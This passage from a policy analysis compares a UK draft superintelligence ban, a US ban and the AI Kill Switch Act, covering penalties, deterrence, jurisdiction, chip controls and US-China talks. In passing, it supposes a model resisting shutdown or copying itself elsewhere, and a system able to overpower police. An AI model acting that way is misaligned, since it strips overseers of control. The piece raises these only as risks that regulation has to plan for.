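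The summary compares the bill's maximum prison term of 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That maximum is lower than the 25-year minimum that federal law sets for making an atomic weapon without authority.

A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government order AI models shut down but would not ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers would have to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director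 of national intelligence.

| | UK draft | US ban | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an order | A suspected breach, or a dangerous precursor skill | A dangerous system | A risk of catastrophic harm |
| Possible orders | Stop an activity or stop using a system | Disconnect, modify or disable a system | Slow a model, limit access, suspend it or shut it down |
| Maximum penalty for individuals | Life in prison | 20 years in prison | No prison terms announced |
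| Maximum penalty for companies | £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, plus daily fines | Dissolution | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order |
| What happens to the model | Destruction after a conviction | Destruction under the department's supervision, if it is a superintelligence | The company keeps it as evidence |

The Kill Switch Act would be useful after an accident, but it has large gaps as a way to prevent superintelligence. It generally covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys a training run of about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times the threshold in the American ban. The revenue test could also exempt a company that spent billions of dollars on a model and never sold it.

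The Act also relies on the developer's own shutdown switch, which could fail if a model resisted shutdown or had already copied itself elsewhere. Consulting two other officials could also cause delay. The graduated measures need not, because officials could order a complete shutdown immediately if the threat was severe enough.

Under the American ban, the last step, dissolving the company, would cause the longest delay. Delaware, not the federal government, charters many large American companies, so a dissolution would probably lead to years of litigation. Meanwhile, somebody would have to guard the model, which creditors would want to sell. The department should take control of the model before anyone starts to wind up the company.

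### Whether the penalties would deter

A fine deters a company if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is more than the company expects to gain. A company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion faces a maximum British fine of $5 billion. If it expects to gain $20 billion, that fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. At a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $40 billion.

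The British draft also lets the court impose a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an offence continues, or about $6.8 million a day for this company. At that rate, daily fines would take six years to bring the total, including the original $5 billion, to $20 billion. The company wouldn't pay until after a trial, so the daily fine puts little immediate pressure on it to stop.

Section 10 might make the fine much larger, because it treats each day of a continuing offence as a new offence. A prosecutor could then ask for 10% of turnover for each day, which would cost this company $20 billion after four days. But if Parliament had meant that, it would have had little reason to include a separate daily fine, and courts usually resolve doubts about a penalty in the defendant's favour.

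The fine could also be much smaller, because the draft bases it on the turnover of the convicted "person" and doesn't mention the rest of the corporate group. If a court convicted only a British subsidiary with a turnover of £100 million, the maximum would be £18 million. To get a larger fine, prosecutors would have to convict the foreign parent as well, or Parliament could copy the Online Safety Act, which can make a parent company jointly liable.

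Forfeiture changes the calculation, because a company that loses the model also loses the gain. If *L* is everything else it loses when caught, breaking the law has a negative expected value when *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*). The table applies this formula to the same company, assuming it is worth $500 billion.

| What happens if the company is caught | Losses besides the $20bn gain | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
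|---|---|---|
| It pays the fine but keeps the gain | $5bn | No chance is high enough |
| It pays the fine and loses the model | $5bn | More than 80% |
| It also loses half its turnover for six months because of a suspension | $17.5bn | More than 53% |
| The government dissolves it | $500bn | About 4% |

These figures assume that detection always leads to punishment. If inspectors catch 80% of violators but prosecutors convict only half of those, the chance of punishment is 40%, which is too low in every row except the last.

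A government may be reluctant to dissolve a company, even though dissolution looks like an excellent deterrent on paper. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but most of the firm's staff had gone by then. A president would be even more reluctant to close a company whose models ran in hospitals and government offices, and its executives would know this.

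Prison works differently from a fine because a company can't serve an executive's sentence. A chief executive might risk $5 billion of shareholders' money but not ten years in prison. Engineers would face the threat of prison too, and a company can't train a model if enough of them refuse to work on it. The length of the sentence probably matters less than the likelihood of getting one. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist who reviewed the research in 2013, found much better evidence for the deterrent effect of certain capture than for that of long sentences.

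A developer might also believe that superintelligence would be worth trillions of dollars, or would save the world if the right company built it first, and no realistic fine would deter them. If the finished system could overpower the police, its owner might not expect any punishment. Suspension is therefore the most important power, because it can stop the work without first convincing a jury or changing the developer's mind.

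### Work done in another country

Under section 38 of the British draft, every offence requires a substantial part of the work to take place in the United Kingdom. Organisational steps count as well as computing, so a London team that designed and managed a training run in Virginia could commit an offence, and so could an American executive who directed work in London. But if the company moved the London team to Virginia as well, the work would fall outside the Act.

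Parliament could extend the ban to British citizens and companies abroad, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. British engineers doing banned work in San Francisco would then be committing a crime under British law, even if the work was legal there, but Britain would struggle to bring them home for trial. Its extradition treaty with the United States requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so American courts would be unlikely to send anyone back unless Congress passed a ban too.

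Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests shows how much extradition matters. American prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. Oliver Schmidt, a less senior manager, went on holiday to Florida, where the FBI arrested him at Miami airport. A judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

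### Would a ban just move the work elsewhere?

The British government used this argument in September when it rejected a kill switch. In LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". That is true, but it is a better argument against Britain acting alone than against ministers having the power, since they might still need to shut down a dangerous system in a British data centre.

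Supporters of an international ban largely agree that a country acting alone would have limited effect. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Even if the United States and China both halted, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years unless they enforced the halt on others.

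Instead of moving its chips, a developer could rent 10,000 H100s abroad for 29 days for about $17 million at the price used above. If only Britain had a ban, London-based Google DeepMind could move its most advanced work to its parent company's offices in California. Britain would lose the researchers and the tax revenue, and its inspectors would lose access to the work.

If a developer moved abroad, its new host country would still need a supply of chips. The American ban would make export controls part of US policy against superintelligence, and the hardware export ban in US Senate bill S. 4214 would serve the same purpose. Because American companies design most AI chips, the United States could use these controls to discourage other countries from taking in its developers. Britain has no similar control over the chip supply, so a British ban would depend on other countries joining.

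Chip controls work slowly because existing chips stay in use, and they annoy China, whose cooperation a global ban would need. The United States already bars Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that he saw no reason to ease the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. That week a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused Washington of using safety limits to assert control over AI. The longer China goes without American chips, the more reason it has to make its own, which will make the controls less effective.

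The US government can restrict exports of AI models as well as chips. Business Standard reports that the government briefly used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's models. The controls kept foreign users from existing American models, but they wouldn't stop a foreign developer from training a new one.

Scher and colleagues would offer countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined the ban. They expect nearly every other state to follow if the United States and China lead. That is plausible for countries that buy their chips and cloud services from those two, and it is the best answer to the objection. But it assumes that the United States and China reach an agreement, which is the hardest part.

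### Pressure on a state that breaks the agreement

Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, countries that didn't join would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could use "other means at their disposal", which could include cyberattacks or military force, to disrupt or slow the project.

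Sanctions may be too slow. After the International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, the council took more than ten months to impose its first sanctions. In that time, 100,000 H100s could do about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the American threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with existing chips could break out of the agreement quickly. They say that destroying the chips and their supply chain could make breakout take a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could still use existing AI. Members should therefore agree on automatic sanctions in advance rather than negotiate them during a training run.

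Force could make matters worse. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi programme, concluded in 2011 that the attack pushed Iraq into a secret effort to build a bomb. An attack on a data centre could persuade a government to hide its chips in smaller sites. Such an attack would also be far too dangerous against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. If either broke the agreement, the other could impose sanctions, but its strongest threat would be to resume its own work. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret foreign project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

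### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are discussing AI risks but not a ban. After Xi Jinping met Trump in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a separate channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement didn't specify when the channel would open, what kind of incident would justify using it or what information each side would share.

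By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established and the warning channel as still being set up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could help them agree on what counts as a dangerous model. But neither side has agreed to let the other inspect a data centre or check its reports, so the arrangement includes no verification.

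Even the warning channel needs domestic laws to work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Progress was also slow during the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to on-site inspections of each other's missiles until 1987.

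Britain has a broader plan, a "Manchester Compact" that Burnham wants the G20 to agree on at its summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A Reuters report that HeadTopics republished as *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* lists "independent verification of development" among the compact's principles. But 10 Downing Street's description covers only expert checks on companies. It doesn't mention states inspecting each other, limits on training or a ban, and nobody has said who would choose the experts or what access they would have.

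The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December. The Greek site enikos.gr said on 4 December in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of a Politico report, that few people knew what form the compact would take, and that Burnham would probably start private talks in Miami without making a substantive move. The same leaders are due to adopt the American-backed Carolina Principles, the non-binding guidelines against new AI regulators.

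Some governments want to go faster. At the UN in September, 22 countries, including Australia, backed a declaration by Finland and Norway that proposed global oversight of frontier AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026). The Armenian site quotes a person familiar with the British government's thinking, who said the government feared a formal agreement would alienate the White House. It also reports that Washington told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had cleared them, so Britain's access to American models already depends on the White House. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until November 2027 to act, but has not proposed an earlier date for an agreement.
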